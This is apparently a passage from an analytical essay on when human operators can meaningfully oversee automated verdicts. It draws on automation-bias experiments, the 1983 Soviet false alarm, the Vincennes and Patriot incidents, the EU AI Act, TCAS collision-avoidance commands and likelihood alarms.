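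Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, but their data don't support this. The cadets received correct advice in only about 258 of their 516 rounds. If all 229 cases were refusals, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in nearly 90% of those rounds, yet they had scored 77% in practice. Most of the 229 must be rounds in which the cadet was already right and the advice agreed, leaving no answer to change. The same holds for the public's 718 cases, so how often either group rejected correct advice is unknown.

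Keeping an answer in the face of contrary advice need not be distrust either, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. Take a cadet who is right 77% of the time alone and believes that the adviser is right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the odds in favour of the cadet's own answer are

(0.77 × 0.25) / (0.23 × 0.75) = 1.12,

or a 53% chance that the cadet is right. This cadet respects the adviser and should still stand firm. Nor did participants single out the machine. Cadets switched after 6.5% of AI recommendations and 6.1% of human ones, and the young public after 12.1% and 11.1%.

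The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, but the difference was negligible for the young public. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, at 14% and 23%, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact figures. Considering how well an adviser has been tested is sensible, but it couldn't have helped here because the researchers had made well-tested advisers wrong as often as the others. Among all 9,000 people in the earlier survey, good credentials raised switching after AI advice by about two percentage points.

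Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' advantage, but admit they can't prove it. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task hadn't changed and that the average person's knowledge of AI had grown little. Statistical adjustment can't separate the effect of military education from the effect of changes over those three years, because the dates of the two groups don't overlap. The cadets were also volunteers from one country, while the civilians came from nine.

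Skill at the task may matter more than any of this. The young civilians scored 52% in practice, which is about chance. Someone who can't read a wing shape has no evidence of their own to set against the advice, so they are no worse off following it. Kahn and colleagues still found the gap after adjusting for practice scores, but those scores were out of five and so measured skill only roughly.

### One rule for every signal

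A secretary who sends every flagged pupil to the principal and one who waves every flagged bag through have both stopped checking the bags, so how often each is right depends only on how often the red light is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) adopt an existing definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference, which excludes both secretaries. They found only 22 studies that measured this objectively, and 20 of those tested novices.

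Following a single rule is the best anyone can do when the light is the only information, but it becomes a mistake when evidence about the case is within reach. Later experiments by Manzey and colleagues show how people behave when they can check that evidence. In the second experiment, 80 students could check any verdict, which took them away from their sums for about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even students whose alarms were false nine times in ten checked most of them, and they made the right decision after 98% of alarms. Students whose alarms were right 70% of the time made the right decision after only 82%, because they obeyed more of them unchecked. Checking left less time for other work, and the groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 when nobody could check.

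Making the check take 14 seconds had little effect, but giving students a third task changed their behavior considerably. Students with the least reliable alarms now ignored most of them, while those whose alarms were right 70% of the time obeyed most of them without checking. This is what one would expect if ignoring alarms and obeying them are both ways to avoid the effort of checking.

When dangers are rare, most red lights are false alarms, and operators learn to dismiss them. At a security scanner, for example, acting on every red light leads mostly to needless searches. Green lights are nearly always right, so the same operators may also stop looking for weapons the scanner has missed. An operator who ignores red lights and trusts green ones will let a weapon through whether or not the scanner detects it.

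When a system's red lights are usually right, operators will probably dismiss few of them, and the main risk will probably be that they obey a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Operators may accept a larger share of an accurate system's errors, but the system makes fewer errors, so this finding doesn't mean that it is more dangerous overall.

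Operators who can check a signal quickly and have time to do so should rarely dismiss it, though they will sometimes still obey it without checking if it is usually right. A school secretary whose red lights are right 16% of the time would look at the X-ray image on a quiet afternoon but skip it at 8:30 with forty pupils in the queue. An airline that counted ignored alarms only on calm flights, or a hospital that counted overrides only on quiet wards, would underestimate both problems.

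## What an operator who sees only a verdict can add

At 8:30 the secretary can at least choose to look at the X-ray image. Suppose the school takes the tablet away and leaves only the light. There is still a person at the scanner, and the school may describe that person as a safeguard against the scanner's mistakes. The case against this description has four steps:

1. Overseeing a machine means catching at least some of its errors.
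2. To catch an error, a person needs evidence other than the machine's verdict.
3. A bare red or green light provides no such evidence.
4. So a person with only the light can obey it, ignore it or reverse it, but can't tell its wrong verdicts from its right ones.

In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 bags are dangerous, and the scanner flags 95 of them along with 495 safe ones. The table compares the rules the secretary could follow. In the last column, a needless search counts as one unit of harm and a missed weapon as twenty.

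| What the secretary does | Needless searches | Missed weapons | Total errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every light | 495 | 5 | 500 | 595 |
| Opens no bags | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Opens every bag | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Reverses every light | 9,405 | 95 | 9,500 | 11,305 |
| Opens four flagged bags in five, chosen at random | 396 | 24 | 420 | 876 |

If a miss is no worse than a needless search, the secretary should open no bags, because that produces 100 errors, while following the light produces 500. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless search, the secretary should follow the light. In both cases, the best choice is the same for every bag that gets the same colour of light, so the school could have set the rule when it bought the scanner.

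A secretary might hope to do better by using some discretion, opening most of the flagged bags and waving a few through. Without any evidence about the bags, that amounts to choosing at random, as in the last row. The harm is then a weighted average of the harm from obeying every light and the harm from opening no bags:

0.8 × 595 + 0.2 × 2,000 = 876.

The cost of choosing at random is an average of the costs of the two fixed rules, so it is never lower than the cost of the better rule. This holds whatever the costs are and whatever share of the bags the secretary picks.

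### What the operator may know besides the light

The arithmetic is sound, but most operators know more than the colour of a light. The secretary may know how rarely pupils at this school bring weapons, or how much a search upsets them. The scanner's designer may have known neither, so the secretary could be right that the threshold is wrong for the building. However, this knowledge applies equally to every bag. The secretary can use it to work out that 84% of red lights are false, but not which ones. It is therefore a reason for the school to change the rule, which it needs to do only once.

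Facts about a particular bag are more useful, and we can calculate how strong they have to be. After a red light, the odds of a weapon are 19 to 99. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless search, the secretary should wave the bag through only if the odds fall below 1 to 20. An observation about four times as likely with a safe bag as with a dangerous one would be enough. For example, the pupil might take out a steel bottle and send the bag through again, and the light might turn green. Overruling a green light takes much stronger evidence. The odds of a weapon are then 5 to 9,405, so the secretary needs evidence about 94 times as likely with a dangerous bag as with a safe one. A classmate's report of a knife might be that strong, but a nervous look surely isn't.

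The argument also leaves out what the operator can learn after the verdict. A secretary who obeys a red light opens the flagged bag and soon finds out whether the light was wrong, but a missile crew that obeys by firing finds out too late. An operator can also wait for more evidence if the danger allows it.

An operator can do useful work at a scanner without catching any of its errors, for instance by restarting a jammed belt or calming a frightened pupil. These tasks are good reasons to employ someone, but they don't involve checking the scanner's verdicts.

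### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker outside Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled a siren and a big red screen showing the word "launch". The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike". Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

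He was right. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds above an American missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensor, where it looked like hot gas from a rocket.

Few real displays come closer to a bare verdict than Petrov's, but he had other information. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the operators could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm a launch. The picture came from the same satellite as the alarm, but not through the computer program that had raised the alarm. An investigating commission reportedly blamed that program for misprocessing the signal in difficult light, so the picture was the right thing to check.

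In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), Petrov also said that ground radar, which he trusted more than the satellites, could not confirm a launch. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Forden and colleagues put the warning time from radar at up to 15 minutes and from satellites at perhaps 30, so for roughly the first 15 minutes the radar screens would have been empty whether or not the attack was real. Petrov decided after about five minutes, according to GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017).

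The small number of missiles in the alert was another clue. Petrov expected an American attack to be massive, and the National Security Archive quotes him telling *The Washington Post* that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He was also suspicious because the alert had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks so cleanly, and he knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened. The verdict was implausible given this background knowledge, though he had no second measurement. He could use what he knew only because the display gave a number of missiles, which a red light marked "attack" would not have done.

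Petrov's accounts, all given many years later, don't agree. In 2015 he said he'd had no time to think about whether he would start a world war, and had only tried to judge how reliable the computer was. In the 2016 interview that GBH reports, he said he had told himself he would not be the cause of World War III, and had decided more on gut feeling than on logic. He also recalled in that interview that data from other satellites seemed to confirm the strike. But he said more than once that he had been only about 50-50.

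The fact that Petrov was right is not much evidence of good judgement, because every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false and an officer who dismissed them all unread would also have been right every time. He may not have been the last safeguard either. The BBC says retaliation would have been almost certain if the Soviet leadership had believed the warning. Podvig, who describes the procedures in much more detail, finds the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The alarm had apparently gone up the chain of command automatically, and the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command that made a later launch order possible. It would then have waited for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

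Podvig also describes a less famous incident that fits the question better, because the operators received only a command and had no picture to consult. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one centre obeyed. The others recognised the order as an error, presumably because nothing else suggested a crisis. Both incidents support the claim that people need evidence besides the verdict to catch an error, and they show that people can have such evidence even when their display provides none.

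### The USS Vincennes, 1988

According to the official investigation, as described in *Machine Failing* (2024), the combat system on the ship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Aegis, supplied correct altitude data showing the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. The crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. These findings support a narrower claim than that of some analysts, including Kahn and colleagues, who describe the shooting down as a case in which people rejected a correct machine verdict.

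Operators could make that mistake without overruling a verdict. The Aegis display showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to compare readings taken at different times, in their head, on a scratch pad or with a calculator. Only four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on the radar and the decision to fire. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier systems of the same kind. In the 1970s he argued for a rate-of-change indicator, even screaming at his boss, but didn't get it.

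The crew may have read a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft. A reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway suggests that Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number, the label operators use to ask about an aircraft, and that the old number then went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked about the old number would have learned, correctly, that that aircraft was descending. Or someone may have mistaken the shrinking distance to the airliner for a shrinking altitude. Investigators for the Navy and Congress instead blamed "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread the evidence to fit. Later studies put more weight on confusing displays and too much information.

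On any of these explanations, the Vincennes crew had plenty of evidence besides a verdict but couldn't use it in the time they had, so the case is a poor example of what happens to people who see only a verdict. Such evidence may be necessary for catching an error, but it isn't sufficient. The indicator Jaffe wanted could have been almost as simple as a green and red light, since an arrow pointing up or down has only two states. It would have helped by showing one fact about the aircraft and leaving the crew to combine it with others.

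### The Patriot missile batteries, 2003

Operators of the US Army's Patriot air defence system came much closer to seeing only a verdict. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In a third incident, a US F-16 pilot received a warning that a hostile radar was targeting him and fired a missile at it. The radar had locked on to him, but it belonged to a Patriot battery.

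The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shooting. The Patriot crew's radar showed a symbol coming directly at them for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. No answer came, so they fired in self-defence and killed both men in the Tornado. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the airmen didn't know about.

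The Patriot computer already treated the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the IFF query wasn't an independent check. One broken device contributed to the wrong verdict and then appeared to confirm it. To catch the mistake, the crew needed evidence that didn't depend on the Tornado's IFF signal.

Such evidence existed elsewhere, but the crew didn't have access to it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air picture and could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had seen that picture. They had been trained for missile threats in general but not for those specific to Iraq, and had little practice in spotting false alarms.

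The Ministry of Defence says that the crew had about one minute to decide. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, say that an operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision when a Patriot is in automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator intervenes. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held their fire, because the aircraft's path was changing. So waiting could have helped this crew, although it might have killed them if the target had really been a missile. But they had learned to engage early and trust the system.

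US Central Command's investigation found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004). The argument about bare verdicts would predict this finding. The crew acted properly on the evidence they had, and their presence did nothing to stop the error.

Knowing that most of the aircraft in the sky were friendly would not have told the Patriot crews which of their targets were. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If each of the 60 or so Patriot units could have observed every flight, there were up to 2.5 million chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, and even a system that erred once in a million would have made two or three such mistakes. But the crews fired at nine enemy missiles and two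 friendly aircraft, so about 82% of their targets were real. A more specific fact might have cast doubt on one of the two mistakes, since the Tornado was the only one of the eleven targets taken for an anti-radiation missile.

The second shooting took place even though commanders had added a human check. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that after the Tornado's loss they kept the launchers on standby to allow a "second look" before the system could fire. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at a target that didn't exist, and the missile hit the F/A-18, killing its pilot. The second look gave the officer more control over firing but no new evidence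 about the target, and he misunderstood what his order would do.

An Army board concluded that there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for over 35 years, calls this hindsight. If the board was right, that counts against the claim that the operators had only a verdict, but they would still have had to find and weigh the evidence while the missile was in flight.

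Of the three cases, Patriot supports the argument best. But the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked independent evidence largely because it was missing equipment that could have provided it.

### What laws and declarations ask of the human

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess asylum claims, but the Act excludes AI used only for military purposes. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the article calls automation bias. These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from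 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the main list of uses.

An operator who sees only a light and has a few seconds to decide could formally meet most of these requirements. They could study the scanner's error rates before their shift, know that a red light means a 16% chance of a weapon, keep automation bias in mind and have a button that reverses the verdict. But they would have no reason to press it for one bag rather than another. Whether this satisfies Article 14 depends on what "effectively" means. If oversight is effective only when it catches errors, the operator needs evidence besides the light.

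The same article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. With some exceptions for police and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The second person may catch an error the first one missed if both can compare the photographs, but adds nothing if they see only the word "match", because neither can then verify it.

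Military AI has weaker rules. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, make judgements that suit the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". By May 2025, the UN talks on autonomous weapons had produced only a provisional text, under which states would "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

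Both texts treat automation bias as something that training and other measures can reduce, and some of the Patriot evidence supports this. A crew with practice in spotting false alarms might have held fire for a few more seconds. But training could not have given the crew the air picture they lacked. The inquiry described them as "fully trained", so they could have formally met the declaration's request and still made the same mistake. The UN draft is worded more broadly and could cover changes to the display or the communications, though "as much as possible" lets each state decide how far to go.

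The United States had a rule of this kind long before 2003. Hawley says that systems such as Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, officials and developers considered the requirement met even with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

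Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) places the problem earlier, in design. The advocacy group argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a weapon is in service, and wants the US military to certify systems before it awards contracts. The missing altitude indicator on the Vincennes is a good example, because the crew could not have added one on the day, however careful they were. The Tornado is only a partial example. Its inquiry blamed the computer's broad criteria for recognising missiles, but it also blamed missing radio equipment and unloaded IFF codes, both of which the Army could have corrected in the field.

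### How closely people review AI-generated targets

A serious dispute about human review concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that early in the war some of them spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked before authorising a strike. They reportedly used the time mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. The Israeli military denied this, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that military directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

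Kahn and colleagues largely side with the military on how long reviews took. Citing a 2024 report by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they write that the claim about reviews lasting only seconds was "likely incorrect". They say the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

That account answers a different question from the one *+972* raised. A commander who chooses a confidence threshold is deciding how many mistakes to tolerate across all cases, while an analyst who reviews a target is trying to find out whether that case is one of the mistakes. A military could choose its threshold with great care and still review each name for only 20 seconds. The military's directives don't settle the matter either, since the disagreement is about whether analysts followed them. A record of how long analysts spent on each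 name, what they looked at and how often they rejected one would settle it.

Even on *+972*'s account, the officers had slightly more than a verdict. Confirming that someone is a man is an independent check, because the officers assumed that any woman on the list was there by mistake. But it can catch only that kind of mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and 20 of those belong to women (an invented figure). The check removes the 20 and leaves 80 wrong names among 980, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 8%.

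A fast review isn't necessarily a shallow one. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit of 20 people using Maven, a US military system that helps to identify targets, performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 Iraq war. If the software gathered the images and reports, the 20 could still have had time to examine the evidence for each target. If it also weighed that evidence and left them a recommendation to approve, they would have been in much the same position as the secretary without the tablet.

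## Showing the situation or telling the operator what to do

An analyst can receive the evidence about a target or a recommendation to approve it. Designers of cockpit displays face the same choice, but their users have far less time. A status display describes the situation, such as "ice on the tail", while a command display gives an instruction, such as "raise the nose". Both can rely on the same sensors and estimate, so they can be wrong for the same reason.

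The right response to ice on an aircraft depends on where the ice is. Ice on the wings can make them stall, or lose lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. The tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, normally pushes the tail down. If ice makes the tailplane stall, the tail rises and the nose drops, so the pilot must pull the nose up and usually retract the flaps. Pulling the nose up when the wings have stalled makes the stall worse.

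Suppose the system reports ice on the tail when the trouble is on the wings. A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" can compare this diagnosis with other signs. A wing stall tends to shake the whole airframe, while a tailplane stall tends to shake the controls. A pilot who reads "raise the nose" must first work out which diagnosis led to the command. The pilot can do this because the two kinds of stall need opposite responses, but it takes time. Other commands don't reveal the diagnosis at all. "Shut down engine 2" might follow from a fire, an oil leak or a failing bearing, and the pilot wouldn't know which gauge to check.

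A status display helps only pilots who can check it against other evidence, and evidence about ice is often poor. In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) report that 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. (The researchers sent out 6,407 questionnaires, so the pilots who replied may not be typical.) But AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, warns that the tail collects ice faster than the wings and may be out of the pilot's sight. A pilot who sees a thin layer on the wing can therefore infer little about the tail. The autopilot can also mask the effect of ice on the controls.

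### The icing experiment

Sarter and Schroeder compared the two displays in an experiment that Bragg and colleagues summarise. They randomly divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had a status display showing where the ice was, one had a command display showing how to respond, and one had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches on instruments, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with none. The simulator moved and shook as an iced aircraft would, and the aid was right 70% of the time.

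Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% of the time when the aid was right and 89% of the time when it was wrong. These figures combine the status and command displays. If the approaches were otherwise equally difficult, the overall stall rate with an aid was

0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 89% = 39%,

which is worse than having no aid. By the same arithmetic, the aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time to break even. The true figure could be higher or lower, because pilots might obey a more reliable aid more often, whether it was right or wrong.

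Wrong information was especially harmful when it came as a command and when the icing conditions were unfamiliar. A pilot who has never felt a tailplane stall has little experience to judge a wrong message about one. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that the pilots erred mainly by following the aid when the aircraft's motion contradicted it. These were commission errors, since the pilots had better information. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter later studied an aid that continually updated its confidence estimate.

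Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That standard is too strict, because an aid that is sometimes wrong can still prevent more accidents than it causes. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, instead suggest a command for an urgent problem such as a stall, and a status display when a wrong action would be very harmful or there is more time. But a stall on approach is urgent and the wrong response can be fatal, so their two criteria conflict in the situation the experiment tested.

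### Diagnosis, recommendation and full automation

Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in military command decisions, as Manzey and colleagues recount. They compared an aid that organised information with three that recommended decisions to different degrees. All the aids improved decisions when they were right, but when an aid was wrong, people made worse decisions than they did without one. The harm was greatest when the aid recommended a single decision as the best.

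Manzey and colleagues did not find this difference in their own experiment. They had 56 engineering students look after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. A quarter of the students worked without an aid, and the rest had one of three aids. The first diagnosed each fault, the second also listed what to do, and the third also carried out those steps once the student agreed. After 18 correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong one.

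| Kind of help | Students who gave or accepted a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, list and automatic action | 5 of 14 |

With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the aids. All three aids also displayed the diagnosis, so the experiment didn't test a command on its own. That may be why recommending an action did no obvious extra harm, and it suggests that designers don't always have to choose between showing the situation and telling the operator what to do. The cockpit interface that Bragg and colleagues propose, for example, shows where the ice is and how far the pilot can safely pitch or bank the aircraft.

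Students who used the most complete aid identified faults in about 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for those who used the other two aids, but they skipped more of the necessary checks on the most complex faults. When the researchers took the aids away, these students controlled the system slightly worse than they had at the start, while the others had improved.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues found in a meta-analysis of 18 studies that more complete automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people performing worse when it failed. In a later paper, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, they call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, which is roughly the step from a status display to a command.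 Only six of the studies made that comparison, and not all six measured performance after a failure. The failures they measured were breakdowns that left people to do the task by hand, which is a different problem from noticing that an aid's command is wrong.

Most participants in those studies were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator and found no support for the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant stuck while the automation guiding the operators kept working, and that there is no reason why working automation should make people worse at handling a stuck valve. The operators' own ratings did fit the effect. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that the highest level of automation gave the most consistent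 performance and that workload fell even during disruptions. A similar objection may apply here, because a disruption to the work isn't necessarily an error by the automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces.

### The case for commands

With a command, the operator doesn't have to work out what to do from a diagnosis, which there may be no time for in an emergency. The operator also doesn't have to remember a rule they seldom use. A pilot may meet a tailplane stall once in a career, and "ice on the tail" helps only if the pilot remembers that the usual response to a stall is now wrong. A pilot who has practised the manoeuvre can respond to "raise the nose" at once.

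Operators also make mistakes when no display tells them what to do. The unaided pilots in the icing experiment stalled almost a third of the time. Giving people more information can also make their judgement worse. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, according to Cummings and colleagues, operators faced hundreds of alarms within a very short time. They fixed on several wrong explanations and ignored information that didn't fit. Cummings and colleagues also describe military personnel who tried two displays for matching missiles to missions. The detailed display gave them too much work, while the other, on which software had narrowed the options, gave them too little detail to understand the problem.

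Commands are also better than even the clearest status display at coordinating people who have no time to talk to each other.

### Collision-avoidance instructions in airliners

Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate when they will come closest. It first issues a traffic advisory, a status message that shows the crew where the other aircraft is and gives them time to prepare. If the danger remains, it issues a command such as "climb" or "descend", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. Pilots are supposed to start responding within about five seconds.

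When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". If the units displayed only the traffic, each crew would have to guess whether the other aircraft would climb or descend. If both crews chose at random, they would choose the same direction half the time. Showing the other aircraft's position more precisely wouldn't help, because each crew needs to know what the other has decided.

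This arrangement failed on the night of 1 July 2002 near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were at the same altitude on crossing courses. Their controller, working alone at two workstations in Zurich, noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people aboard died.

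Either the controller or TCAS could have prevented the collision if the other had given no command, since the Tupolev could have descended beneath a Boeing that stayed level or climbed above one that descended. But the controller couldn't see what TCAS had commanded, and the Tupolev's crew had only seconds to choose between two opposite commands. They followed the controller instead of TCAS, which is the reverse of automation bias.

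German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets such rules, has since clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. This works because TCAS instructs both aircraft. A rule to follow the controller instead would not have saved these aircraft, because the controller had given the Boeing no instruction and its crew would still have followed TCAS down.

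### When a plain go or no-go is better

The choice between a plain verdict and a fuller display depends on whether the operator's checking would do more good than harm. Consider all the verdicts of one kind, such as all the "go" signals. Let *v* be the share that are right, which is the predictive value. An operator who sees the evidence catches a share *c* of the wrong verdicts, but also overrules a share *w* of the right ones. Each error caught prevents a harm *S*, each mistaken overruling causes a harm *L*, and each check costs *D* in time and effort. The plain verdict is the better display when

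(1 − *v*) × *c* × *S* < *v* × *w* × *L* + *D*.

The left side is the average benefit of checking and the right side is the average harm it does. Urgency favours the plain verdict because delay makes *D* large. High reliability also favours it because there are few errors to catch. If the operator can easily reverse a wrong action, catching the error beforehand prevents little harm, so *S* is small. If the operator has no other evidence, *c* is close to zero, as it was for the secretary without the tablet.

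The formula assumes that people obey the plain verdict. If they have learned to ignore it, a better display won't be enough. The formula also treats each operator separately. Where two parties must act together, as in TCAS, one crew that wrongly overrules the system can turn the other crew's correct response into a collision, which makes *L* even larger.

Many commands from TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, concern aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. Suppose only 1 command in 100 prevents a collision, and crews who stopped to check would recognise half of the needless commands but wrongly ignore a tenth of the necessary ones. If a needless climb counts as one unit of harm, checking prevents 0.99 × 0.5 × 1, or about 0.5 units per command. Even if it takes no time, checking also adds 0.01 × 0.1 × *L* units, where *L* is the harm of a collision. Checking therefore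 does more harm than good if a collision is more than about 500 times as bad as a needless climb, which it surely is. So the crew should obey a command even though it is probably unnecessary. The manoeuvre must be reliably safe, however, and the icing aid failed this requirement because its wrong commands could cause a stall.

A launch team usually has hours to study the weather, and a wrong "go" is much worse than a wrong hold because the team can launch a held rocket another day but can't call one back after launch. Suppose 1 "go" in 1,000 is wrong and would destroy the rocket, a loss as bad as 1,000 days of delay. If experts who see the measurements catch a quarter of these errors and needlessly delay 5% of good launches by a day, their checks prevent losses equal to 0.25 days of delay per "go" but add 0.05 days and take the experts' time. The team should therefore see the evidence behind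 a "go".

A "no-go" is different because obeying every one can be better than letting the team judge. Suppose 1 hold in 100 prevents the loss of a rocket, and the team can recognise 80% of the needless holds. Obeying every hold is still better if the team would overrule more than about 8% of the necessary ones, which it might well do under pressure to launch. A fixed rule, such as no launch within half an hour of nearby lightning, spares the team from arguing about whether to launch in the last minutes of the countdown.

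A program might examine photographs of the eye and report "refer" or "don't refer" to a specialist. A nurse who takes the photographs but can't interpret them has no evidence with which to correct the program, so the verdict alone is enough. A family doctor who knows the patient's symptoms and history may be able to catch an error, and has time to look for one because there is no emergency.

A "don't refer" verdict deserves more scrutiny from the doctor than a "refer" verdict. A specialist will examine everyone the program refers and can correct a needless referral, but perhaps nobody will look at the others again for a year. Suppose 98% of the "don't refer" verdicts are right, and missing a disease is 20 times as bad as a needless appointment. If the doctor catches a fifth of the errors and needlessly refers 5% of the healthy patients, checking prevents harm equal to 0.02 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.08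 needless appointments per verdict and causes 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. The net gain is about 0.03 appointments per verdict. If a needless appointment is as bad as losing half an hour of the doctor's time, the check is worthwhile only if it takes less than a minute. The program should therefore show the photograph beside the verdict, with any suspicious spot marked or a note that it found none.

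## Graded alerts and displayed probabilities

Besides showing the evidence, a display can show how uncertain a verdict is. The program that examines eye photographs could report "probably refer" or "70% chance of disease" instead of "refer". An operator who knows that a verdict is doubtful has a reason to check that case more carefully. But grades and probabilities improve decisions only under certain conditions, and some experiments have found that they make decisions worse.

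### How a likelihood alarm works

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz described likelihood alarms in 1988. Clark and Bustamante (2008) explain in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* that such an alarm encodes the likelihood of danger in the alert itself. The machine still calculates a single estimate, but compares it with two or more thresholds.

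Suppose the school's bag scanner keeps its threshold of 0.30 and gains a second at 0.80. The steel water bottle, at 0.31, now gets an amber light, and the kitchen knife, at 0.97, gets a red one. The pencil case, at 0.29, still gets a green light. The scanner flags the same bags as before, so it is no better at finding weapons, but the secretary can now see which flagged bags are doubtful.

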